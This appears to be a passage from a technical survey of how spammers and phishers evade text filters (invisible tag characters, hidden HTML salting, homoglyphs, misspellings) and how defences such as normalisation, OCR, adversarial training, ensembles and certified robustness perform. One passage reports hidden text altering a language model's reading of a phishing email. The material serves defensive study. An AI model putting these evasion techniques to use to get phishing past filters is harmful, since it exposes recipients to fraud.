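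Splitting words seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's filter. The company says it caught over 99% of the messages with layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, such as sender and link reputation, spam classifiers and impersonation checks. The rest could have been as many as 23,700 messages on the busiest day, and Microsoft does not say how many reached an inbox. It also does not compare these messages with versions that had no tag characters, which would show whether the trick helped at all. The figures describe Microsoft's own product, and filters with fewer layers may have done worse.

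ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change its moderation system's verdict on a message, and that the system treats heavy use of them as suspicious. An unchanged verdict helps only if the system would have blocked the message without those characters, and ActiveCampaign's service still carried most of this campaign.

### Hidden text salting

Unlike tag characters, which break up suspicious words, salting usually adds harmless ones. Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, tracked salting from March 2024 to July 2025. Cisco and Barracuda, whose figures appear below, both sell email protection, so their reports are vendor data.

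Talos found hidden text most often in the body of the email, but also in attachments, headers and the preview line that an inbox shows next to the subject. One phishing email that posed as a health insurer had "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!" hidden in the preview line. Some senders make the text tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background, and others put it in a box with no height or width. The hidden text may be random letters between the parts of a keyword, whole paragraphs, or code comments that an email program never displays.

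Hidden text can also mislead a filter's language detection. An English phishing email imitating the tool shop Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, which, according to Talos, confused Microsoft's language detection. A filter that then applies its French rules may miss English phrases it would otherwise have recognised.

Barracuda reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million messages with hidden text since April. The visible part promised gift cards or warned that reward points were about to expire. The hidden part was stories, conversation or project notes, with words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The senders hid this text in several ways at once, so that it would stay off the screen even if one method failed. Barracuda says that language models let attackers write different filler for every message, which makes it harder to recognise a campaign by its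 repeated text.

Filler made of neutral words can work against a filter that uses TF-IDF, which depends on each word's share of the text. It wouldn't affect the invented filter, which adds up weighted counts, because neutral words have a weight of zero. Barracuda gives the example of a dangerous 20-word passage in a 400-word invisible story. A word that occurs once, in the visible passage, makes up 5% of that passage but only 0.24% of all 420 words, so its TF-IDF value falls to 1/21 of what it was.

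Language models are also vulnerable if they receive an email's complete code. Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small model, the code of one phishing email and asked for the email's intent and sentiment. Adding a little hidden text changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "positive" in one trial and from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting" in another. This shows that the attack is possible, but a test on one email can't show how often it works.

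### Detected is not delivered

Barracuda's figure of one million counts the messages it detected. The company doesn't say how many got past its own filter or anyone else's and reached recipients. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), nevertheless described them as a million emails that evaded security. Microsoft's daily counts also measure detection, as they record matches with a search rule.

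*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how common the practice is. It covers 386 phishing emails that users reported to a French organisation in 2024. Since users saw these emails, each had reached a mailbox, though perhaps only its junk folder.

| Technique | Share of the 386 emails |
|---|---|
| Main message in an image | 47.0% |
| Hidden meaningful text | 15.3% |
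| Long hidden random strings | 15.1% |
| Words split by HTML code | 4.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.3% (one email) |

The hidden passages came from news articles, Wikipedia and ordinary business emails. Dalmiere and colleagues also ran all the messages through SpamAssassin, which gives higher scores to messages that look more like spam, and estimated how each technique was related to the score, allowing for the others. Neither kind of hidden text had a statistically significant link with the score, though the estimates pointed towards higher scores with great uncertainty. Putting the message in an image was associated with slightly lower scores. The result applies to one version of a free filter, and the senders may have been trying to evade others.

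Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, worked with a much larger collection of 2.9 million phishing emails. They had to remove hidden text to recover what recipients saw, but did not measure how common it was. In one email, the code for a button labelled "Download SSA Document" had the digits "33191" inserted repeatedly between the visible letters.

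### Normalisation

Microsoft's first piece of advice is to "normalize before you match". A filter can delete invisible characters from its own copy of a message before classifying it. This rejoins the two halves of "free", so the hypothetical filter matches the word. Recipients still get the original message, with its flag emoji and line breaks intact. The filter may lose some information about where Thai or Khmer words end.

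It is hard to know which characters a filter should delete. *Fall of Giants* lists 24 zero-width characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect, though other programs may display some of them. A filter that removed only the familiar zero-width characters would have missed the tag characters used in 2026.

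Unicode's standard forms make the encoding of text consistent, but they aren't designed to remove invisible characters. NFC gives one encoding to characters that software can store in more than one way, such as "é", which may be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent. NFKC also replaces variants such as extra-wide letters with ordinary ones. *Institutional Books* uses NFKC only for internal comparisons, because NFKC discards distinctions that matter to readers. The paper removes zero-width spaces in a separate step.

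Neither form changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". That takes a table of look-alike characters, which Boucher and colleagues call "daunting" to compile because Unicode is so large. The table also has to be applied selectively, since replacing Cyrillic letters throughout a Russian email would garble it for a filter trained on normal Russian. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of invisible marks in text, notes that the look-alike mapping it tested leaves invisible characters in place. Checking for mixed alphabets can expose the Cyrillic letter in "paypal", but it misses extra-wide Latin letters because they belong to the same alphabet as the rest of the word. An operator therefore needs to combine several of these steps.

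Talos recommends removing hidden HTML text before a message reaches the classifier, but the program that removes it has to recognise every way of hiding text. Park and colleagues removed passages that the code explicitly marked as hidden or not to be displayed. This rule would miss white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero.

### Rare characters as evidence

Tag characters hardly ever occur in legitimate mail, so they can help a filter identify spam, just as "V1agra" did in Graham's filter. Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong warning sign except in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales.

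Invisible characters are a more reliable sign of spam when a campaign is using them. About 96% of the matches in Microsoft's data fitted the finance campaign, so blocking every match would have been right nearly all the time. Before the campaign, however, most matches were harmless. Few legitimate messages were at risk in either case, but they included mail between people who work on email security. Microsoft therefore suggests combining the characters with other features, such as the pattern of the senders' names.

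Hidden HTML text is weaker evidence of spam because legitimate senders also use it. Marketing emails contain invisible images that record when someone opens the message. Some also include separate layouts for phones and computers, and display only the one that fits the screen. Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but its sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, which may not be typical of all mail. The free filter Rspamd has a rule for messages with many invisible parts. Comparing the hidden text with the visible text may be more informative, since a second layout should repeat the visible offer and unrelated hidden text would therefore be more suspicious.

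### Classifying the displayed page

A filter can avoid most of these questions by working from what the recipient sees. It renders the message, takes an image of it, and extracts the words with optical character recognition (OCR). This also recovers text that senders have put in images, the most common technique in the French sample.

Boucher and colleagues ran OCR on 500 altered sentences for each kind of change before passing them to a translation model. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It sometimes misreads homoglyphs, and its mistakes on normal text lowered translation quality for unaltered sentences by 6.2%. A spam filter might tolerate such errors better than a translator, since one misread word rarely decides a message's label, but Boucher and colleagues did not test one.

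In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026) built the method into a phishing detector. Their program converts the email and common attachments into a PDF and reads it with OCR. It then looks for the organisation the sender claims to represent and compares the sender's address with that organisation's official domains. It raises an alarm if they do not match and the email asks the recipient to do something, such as click a link.

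To test the first step, Liu and colleagues inserted zero-width characters, text hidden by HTML, and white text on a white background at random positions in emails from a set of 385. None of it appeared in the text that PiMRef extracted. They did not measure how many phishing emails PiMRef caught after these insertions, and they did not search for hidden text that OCR would still pick up. In separate tests without salting, PiMRef caught 91.2% of the phishing emails in one collection and 93.1% in another, and flagged 1.2% of legitimate messages in a third.

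Speed is a possible obstacle. PiMRef's median time of 0.05 seconds per email covers recognising and checking the sender's identity, but may not include converting the email to an image. If the conversion took half a second, a provider with 100 million emails a day would need about 580 processors running continuously. A large provider could afford this, and Microsoft says its filter can already read images of messages. A smaller provider could use the method only on emails that contain hidden text or unusual characters.

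An email with two layouts may display one text on a phone and another on a computer, so a filter that checks only one layout can miss the text shown in the other. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes another risk, in which someone who has tampered with an OCR program can make it add invisible characters to the text it produces.

A filter that reads the displayed text perfectly still has to deal with visible tricks such as misspellings and synonyms. PiMRef checks the sender's identity instead of judging the wording, which limits it to messages that pose as someone else. Liu and colleagues exclude ordinary advertising spam from its scope, and it may find no mismatch when a fraudulent lender uses an invented name and a matching web domain.

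## Cleaning the input and training on attacks, 2019 to 2026

A filter's operator can counter visible misspellings such as "fr3e" by correcting the spelling before classification, converting words into numbers that change little when a letter changes, or training the classifier on misspelled messages. All three help against some edits but usually reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

### Correcting the spelling first

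Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a spelling corrector for mistakes an attacker chooses. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same description. A small LSTM then reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews with an artificial typing error in each word.

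The corrector has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. When it does not recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

In the main test, the attacker tried every possible edit to a single inner letter until BERT mislabelled the review. The table shows how often each corrector restored a word wrongly in a separate test, and how many reviews BERT labelled correctly in the main test with that corrector's help.

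| Corrector | Words restored wrongly | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Free spelling checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second network for unknown words | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| "a" for unknown words | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate corrector did not give the best protection. An attacker needs only one misspelling that leads to the wrong label, so it also matters how many different texts the attacker can get through to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues call this sensitivity:

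sensitivity = average of (different inputs that reach the classifier / misspelled versions tried)

For BERT, 30.3% of misspellings produced distinct inputs when the corrector left unknown words unchanged, 14.7% when it used the second network, and 11.3% when it replaced unknown words with "a". An attacker who tries 100 misspellings of a word therefore has about 30, 15 or 11 different inputs that might fool BERT.

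The corrector ignores the order of the inner letters, so it can tell "trial" from "trail" only by the rest of the sentence. It also loses rare words when it replaces them with "a". This reduced BERT's accuracy at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing from 89% to 84% without any attack, because the corrector had changed correctly spelled names. A spam filter would also lose the disguised spelling as evidence of spam, unless the operator added an artificial word for each correction, much as POPFile did.

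### One code for similar spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups and gives the classifier only the code for each word's group, without trying to recover the intended word. If all the likely misspellings of a word lead to the same code, the attacker gains nothing by misspelling it.

However, different words can share a misspelling. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", and "aet" from "at" or "abet". Putting all such words in one group makes the codes very stable, but it also joins words that have no misspelling in common. "At" and "about" end up together because each shares a misspelling with "abet". The classifier then can't distinguish these two common words.

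Jones and colleagues therefore balance two aims:

Φ = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Stability falls when the misspellings of a word, especially a frequent one, can get several different codes. Fidelity falls when frequent words share a code, but only slightly when a rare word joins a frequent one. The program starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that raise Φ most, stopping when no merger would raise it. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, so "aet" is treated as "at". To make the codes usable with BERT, the program writes each one as the most frequent word in its group.

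The attacker in this study could make one edit in each word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even a four-word sentence, "the movie was miserable", has 431,842,320 versions under this rule. But most of them produce the same few sequences of codes, so a program can check every sequence. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every permitted version had the same codes.

The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks, including judging film reviews and recognising paraphrases. The last row counts a text as correct only if BERT labels every permitted version correctly. The other rows come from a limited search for damaging misspellings.

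| Defence for BERT | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Corrector by Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Codes for groups of words | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The codes lowered accuracy on ordinary text by ten percentage points. Some of the tasks depend on exact wording, which might explain part of the loss, but accuracy on film reviews fell by about as much, from 93.8% to 83.1%. A mail provider could not accept such a loss, though Jones and colleagues did not test a spam filter. Their result also doesn't cover words with more than one edit, such as "v-i-a-g-r-a".

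### RETVec in Gmail

Google's researchers looked for a method that reduces accuracy less. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a replacement for the tokeniser and its table of embeddings that needs no vocabulary. The method takes the first 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 digits. A small network compresses these into an embedding of 256 numbers.

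Bursztein and colleagues trained this network on words from 157 languages and on misspelled versions with up to four errors. The training moves embeddings of the same word's versions closer together and embeddings of different words further apart, so "Fr3e" should end up near "free" instead of becoming an unknown token or three unrelated pieces.

They then attacked small BERT classifiers for news articles with DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues. On average, the attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against the classifier with RETVec and 71.3% of the time against one with a common tokeniser that splits words into pieces. Accuracy without an attack was slightly higher with RETVec, at 93.7% against 89.8%. Most of the protection seems to come from the binary encoding, because the attacks succeeded only 45.6% of the time when the researchers left out the pretrained network.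 That network helped more with random typing errors, raising accuracy by up to 15%.

RETVec discards everything after the 16th character of a word. This seldom matters in normal writing, since more than 95% of the words in the training data were shorter. But if someone removes all the spaces from a comment, as in the 2018 attacks on hate-speech classifiers, RETVec would probably encode only the beginning of the comment.

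In a blog post, Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved the spam detection rate of Gmail's text classifier by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. Bursztein and colleagues explain what appears to be the same result more clearly. At a false-positive rate of 0.80%, the classifier with RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed, which raised the share of all spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points. The old classifier must therefore have missed about 134 of every 10,000 spam messages, and the new one about 83. The total amount of spam caught could have risen by 38% only if the old classifier had missed more than a quarter of all spam.

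That is still a useful gain for a large provider. RETVec also reduced the model's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%, according to Google, which may have been reason enough to adopt it. It is unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from better handling of disguised words.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the classifier. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the error J small on the training texts. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst version of each text that an attacker could reach:

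minimise over θ: Σ max J(x′, y), where the maximum is over all x′ in S(x)

Finding the altered version of a text that most misleads a classifier requires a separate search for each text, and the result changes whenever the model's weights change. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes a white-box form, which builds the alterations into the error that training minimises, from a black-box form, which trains a general-purpose model to cope with altered texts.

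*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* compares a white-box method with training on random character errors. The white-box method computes the slope g of DistilBERT's error with respect to the embeddings and shifts them a small distance in that direction:

δ = ε · g / |g|

Training then minimises the error on the original embeddings plus half the error on the shifted ones. With 20% of the characters in the test emails corrupted, this white-box method raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, to 60.5%, compared with 91.6% for training on corrupted text. Combining the two methods gave 93.2%. The white-box method probably helped so little because a shifted embedding still belongs to the same token, whereas a typing error breaks the word into different tokens.

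The errors in this test were random insertions, deletions and replacements of characters, the same three kinds as in training. Attackers who choose their edits are harder to train against. When Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly attacked BERT and retrained it on the reviews it got wrong, its accuracy after one chosen edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. BERT had learned to handle the altered words it saw in training, but the attacker could misspell other words.

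Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, had better results with phishing emails. They trained three small networks that read an email character by character. The best one labelled 97.7% of unaltered emails correctly. Its accuracy fell to 96.0% when DeepWordBug-style edits changed up to 10% of the characters in the phishing emails. After Chiper and Ionescu added altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails to the training data, accuracy on attacked emails rose to 98.6%.

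Oddly, the network did better on attacked emails after this training than it had on unaltered ones before. Only phishing emails had been altered, so the network may have learned to treat garbled text as a sign of phishing. That would help against this attack, but it could also make the network block legitimate emails with many typing errors. Chiper and Ionescu don't report how the retrained network did on unaltered mail, which might have shown whether this happened.

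### Rewriting a post before judging it

Chai and colleagues designed their 2025 framework to help a harmful-post classifier handle attacks it wasn't trained on. The framework assumes that an altered post still means the same as the original, and that the classifier would usually recognise that meaning in other words. A language model rewrites the post several times, and the framework combines the scores of all the versions.

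Suppose a disguised insult gets a harmfulness score of 0.3, and four rewritten versions get 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The average of all five scores is 0.7, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes the post. Rewriting tends to remove misspellings and unusual synonyms, and the attacker does not know which new wording the classifier will receive.

The full system has several classifiers score each version. It gives less weight to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary widely between versions that should have the same meaning. Chai and colleagues train the classifiers and the weighting in turn on attacked texts, using separate data for each. They report higher accuracy under attack in detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist posts.

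The method discards the author's exact wording, which sometimes contains the insult, as in "democRATs". It also fails if the language model gives a code word the wrong meaning, because every rewrite then repeats the mistake. And it takes a lot of computation, since using four rewrites and three classifiers means generating four texts and running fifteen classifications for every post.

### Text-message filters on real phones

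Salman and colleagues tested filters that people can install or buy, then tried to build a better one. They drew on a collection of about 67,000 texts dating from 2012 to 2024, and reserved 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing. They sent messages to three phone apps from a newly registered SIM card, so the apps could not use the sender's reputation. They also tested three online services and downloaded 33 freely available models, 11 of which worked.

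| System | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Plino (service) | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam (service) | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter (service) | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate free model | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The services did badly partly because they were designed for email or general text. Salman and colleagues created the attacks by altering spam messages from the test set. Most of the visible attacks changed one character in words from a list of 500 spam keywords. None changed links or contact details, which the spammer needs to get replies.

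They also checked whether messages altered with invisible characters, homoglyphs and reordering instructions reached an Android phone and an iPhone intact. They sent ten messages of each type by ordinary SMS and by RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and homoglyphs survived, but the sending app corrupted the reordering instructions, so laboratory results for that attack are weak evidence about spam on phones. The check used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may alter messages differently.

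Mezo caught 89.6% of the unaltered attack messages. It caught 47.3% when a keyword contained an extra space, 42.6% with invisible characters and 41.2% with homoglyphs. The other two apps caught between 40% and 55% under these three attacks. The paper gives no attack results for the services.

The tokeniser again seems to have mattered among the free models. Invisible characters reduced the share of spam caught by one DistilBERT model from 97.7% to 91.3%. For a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a different tokeniser, the share fell from 99.7% to 17.6%.

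Salman and colleagues then trained seven classifiers of their own. A small version of BERT was the most accurate, and it performed well against most attacks but not against homoglyphs. They retrained one copy of it on examples of every attack and another on only inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows how much of the spam each version caught.

| Change to the spam | Ordinary training | Trained on inserted letters and invisible characters | Trained on all attacks |
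|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Space inserted in a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Training on inserted letters also helped against other visible changes. The partly trained BERT came within 0.3 percentage points of the fully trained one, or did slightly better, on deleted, swapped and replaced letters and on substituted words. On homoglyphs it remained almost 20 points behind. Homoglyphs are now well known, so an operator can train on them or replace them through Unicode normalisation, but a new trick could leave a similar gap.

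The paper reports an attack set of 300 messages, but some of its percentages, such as 84.95%, are impossible with 300 messages and would fit 392. At either size, a difference of one or two points is only a few messages, but the improvement against homoglyphs is far too large to be chance.

The source of the training attacks is also unclear. Salman and colleagues write in one passage that they made them from 10% of the spam in the test set, and in another that they used 10% of the spam in the training set. If the first is right, BERT may have trained on some of the 300 attack messages later used to test it, about 30 if the sampling was random. Even if BERT had memorised all 30, it would still have needed to catch nearly all of the other 270 to reach 99.5%, so the overlap cannot explain most of the improvement. The 79.7% result does not have this problem, because Salman and colleagues state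 that none of the training attacks behind it came from the evaluation messages.

Training on all attacks raised the false-positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 3 to about 8 in 1,000 legitimate messages.

### Letting a single vote decide

To prepare for attacks missing from the training data, Salman and colleagues combined classifiers that use different tokenisers into ensembles. Their best ensemble consisted of the partly trained BERT, an LSTM that reads whole words, and fastText, which can also use parts of words. They compared three rules for combining the classifiers' votes.

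| Votes needed to flag a message | Unaltered spam caught | Spam with inserted spaces caught | Spam with homoglyphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.7% | 97.2% | 88.6% |
| Two of three | 99.2% | 83.2% | 48.6% |
| All three | 92.3% | 45.7% | 20.6% |

With the one-vote rule, a spammer has to fool every classifier with the same message. The ensemble caught 88.6% of the homoglyph messages (the paper's text also gives 91.42%), compared with 79.7% for its BERT classifier alone. Requiring two votes made the ensemble much worse than BERT alone, because the two weaker classifiers could outvote it.

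Under the same rule, a legitimate message is blocked if any one classifier mistakes it for spam, so the classifiers' false alarms add up. The ensemble flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, about ten times as many as BERT with ordinary training. If 5% of all messages were spam, more than a third of the messages it flagged would be legitimate.

Nearly all of these false alarms come from the LSTM, which on its own flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages. It also caught 72.4% of the homoglyph messages, far more than fastText or BERT with ordinary training. It may have learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam, as the network for Enron emails seems to have done. That would explain both figures, because homoglyphs turn keywords into unknown words, and legitimate messages also contain unknown words, such as unusual names and slang.

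Adding more classifiers brought little benefit. With only ordinary training, an ensemble of three classifiers caught 83.4% of the homoglyph messages and an ensemble of seven caught 85.0%, but false positives rose from 2.9% to 11.4%. Salman and colleagues recommend the larger ensembles only where there is a lot of spam and losing a legitimate message does little harm.

For bank alerts and one-time passwords, they recommend requiring a majority or all of the votes to keep false positives low. Their own results suggest that the BERT trained on all attacks is a better choice. It flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and caught 99.5% of the homoglyph spam, while the majority rule caught less than half of it. The one-vote ensemble makes the most sense when the operator expects unfamiliar attacks and can hold suspicious messages for review instead of deleting them.

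### Attackers who know the defence

Salman and colleagues tested the retrained BERT on messages they had altered before retraining it. A real spammer can look for changes that fool the retrained filter. Adaptive testing imitates this by searching for such changes again with the defence in place.

Suppose a corrector D prepares the text for a classifier f. In a weak test, the tester finds an altered message x′ that f mislabels and then checks whether D repairs it. In an adaptive test, the tester looks for an x′ such that f(D(x′)) is wrong. In the running example, the corrector may turn "prizze" back into "prize". But an attacker who tries other misspellings on the complete system might find that the corrector turns "prie" into "price", a word with little weight in the filter, and so helps disguise the advertisement.

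Pruthi and colleagues searched for attacks on their complete system, but allowed only one or two edits per review. With one edit, BERT and the corrector labelled 75.0% of the film reviews correctly. When Jones and colleagues let the attacker edit every word, accuracy fell to 53.2%. The defence worked as reported, but only when the number of edits was limited.

Google published RETVec's code, so an attacker can build a substitute classifier with the same encoding, although Gmail's own classifier remains secret. Publication also lets independent researchers look for weaknesses before spammers use them. An attacker who sees the one-vote ensemble's three scores could search for a message that lowers the highest one. This is harder than fooling one classifier, but Salman and colleagues did not measure how much harder.

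Even an adaptive test can only show that a particular search failed to find an error. If a classifier labels 53% of texts correctly under one attack, a better search may find errors on some of those texts, so 53% is an upper limit on its accuracy against the strongest permitted attacker. The search by Jones and colleagues kept only five promising versions at a time and tried a small sample of each word's misspellings, so the corrector's accuracy against that attacker is probably much lower.

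## Classifiers with proven limits on evasion, 2019 to 2026

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's answer on a given text, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies language models, gives the usual form. A text w has the certified radius d if

f(w′) = f(w) for every w′ that differs from w in at most d tokens

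Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change to the text would alter the label. The classifier's accuracy on the test set under any permitted attack is at least this high.

Jones and colleagues could check every permitted misspelling of a sentence because most of these misspellings led to the same few codes. Other classifiers don't have this shortcut. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ versions per film review when an attacker may replace each word with one of a few similar words (*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, 2019).

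Testing every allowed version of a short sentence is barely feasible, but it reveals errors that a search can miss. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three keyboard typos in sentences from film reviews. A character network trained on HotFlip's attacks labelled 74.9% of the sentences correctly when HotFlip attacked it, but only 25.8% when the researchers tested every version. In one sentence, changing "seen" to "sern" was enough to cause an error, but HotFlip did not find that change.

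### Boxes around the allowed words

Both 2019 papers use interval bounds, which cover all versions of a text in one calculation. Suppose a small network classifies the message "free prize", and the attacker may write "complimentary" for "free" and "award" for "prize". The network stores two numbers for each word:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| free | 4 | 1 |
| complimentary | 3 | 2 |
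| prize | 3 | 1 |
| award | 2 | 0 |

It adds up the first numbers of the two words to get a, adds up the second numbers to get b, and computes

h = max(0, a − b) and z = h − 1

It blocks the message if z is above 0. To certify the message, a program does the following:

1. It draws a box around each word and its substitutes. For "free" and "complimentary", the first number lies between 3 and 4 and the second between 1 and 2. For "prize" and "award", the ranges are 2 to 3 and 0 to 1.
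2. It adds the ranges, so a lies between 5 and 7 and b between 1 and 3.
3. It combines the smallest a with the largest b, and the largest a with the smallest b. This puts h between 2 and 6 and z between 1 and 5.

All possible values of z are above 0, so none of the four versions gets through.

The lowest score of any real version is 2. The calculation gave a lower bound of 1 because it combined the first number of "award" with the second number of "prize", and no word has both. If the network subtracted 2.5 instead of 1, the calculated range of z would be −0.5 to 3.5 and the program would not issue a certificate, although every real version would still score at least 0.5. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists.

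Larger networks repeat these steps layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit is

z_low = Σ (positive weights × lower limits) + Σ (negative weights × upper limits) + b

and the upper limit swaps the two. The whole check costs about as much as running the network twice, but the slack grows with every layer. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary error and the worst error that the intervals allow. They started with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network on film reviews.

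| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network in the last row, a better search among the allowed substitutes could lower the 75.0% by at most 0.8 points. Training for this guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

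Jia and colleagues also considered treating all similar words as one word, which would have made the proof trivial. But this would have put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including both "good" and "bad", because a chain of similar words can link two words that are not similar to each other.

Interval bounds work poorly for deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain usable bounds for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

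### Voting over random copies

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided this problem by ignoring the network's internals. Their program makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from a list of related words, and lets the classifier vote on the copies. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's list instead, but the two lists largely overlap. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its synonyms. The vote share can then change by at most

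1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

If the overlap is 90% for both words of "free prize", the vote for spam can fall by at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percentage points. A vote above 69% is therefore safe, since it stays above 50%.

The method works with any classifier. With BERT, it certified 87.35% of film reviews. Ordinary BERT correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. With a smaller network, certified accuracy rose from 65.6% to 81.2% as the maximum list length increased from 20 to 100 words. With lists of up to 1,000 words, the copies were so garbled that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5%.

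SAFER's proof covers only synonyms from a table fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply if a spammer uses a substitute outside the table. *S-GBT* (2026) still covers only substitutes from a fixed number of each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need a table of synonyms. It replaces most of the words in each copy of the text with a mask symbol. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to search rankings, explains that if an attacker has altered only a few words, the masking will probably hide most of them.

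Take a 20-word spam message that the classifier sees many times, each time with four random words visible. If the spammer replaces one word, the new word is visible in 4/20 = 20% of the copies. The other 80% are identical to copies of the original message and get the same votes. At worst, all the affected copies switch from "spam" to "legitimate", so a vote above 70% for spam stays above 50%. With r replaced words in a text of n words, k of them visible, the share of affected copies is

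1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n.

| Replaced words | Affected copies, 4 visible | Vote needed | Affected copies, 2 visible | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 37% | 87% | 19% | 69% |
| 3 | 51% | impossible | 28% | 78% |
| 5 | 72% | impossible | 45% | 95% |

Hiding more words lets the program certify more replacements, but leaves the classifier fewer words to use. *MaskPure* (2024) tested RanMASK on news articles. With 40% of the words hidden, RanMASK was 96.2% accurate and could withstand one replaced word in the median case. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the median rose to five words.

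### How certain the vote is

A 20-word text has only 4,845 different copies with four visible words, so a program could classify them all. An email of 228 words with 23 visible has far too many, so the program estimates the vote from a random sample. Researchers typically use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its vote share, then calculate a lower limit that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence.

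Suppose the classifier labels 2,900 of 4,000 copies of the 20-word message, or 72.5%, as spam. The lower limit is about 71%, enough to certify one replacement. If it labeled 73 of only 100 copies as spam, the limit would be about 65%, too low to certify even one replacement.

These certificates are slightly weaker than those from interval bounds, which don't depend on chance. For any given text, there is up to a 5% risk that the sample was unrepresentative and the program issued a certificate it should have withheld. Using more copies allows a stricter confidence level but takes more computation.

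### Inserted and deleted words

RanMASK's proof holds only if the altered text has as many words as the original. Masking does not change a text's length, so if a spammer puts "Hello" in front of the 20-word message, every masked copy has 21 places and none is identical to a copy of the original. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a single added word therefore voids the certificate. This is a serious gap for spam filters, because good word attacks only add words.

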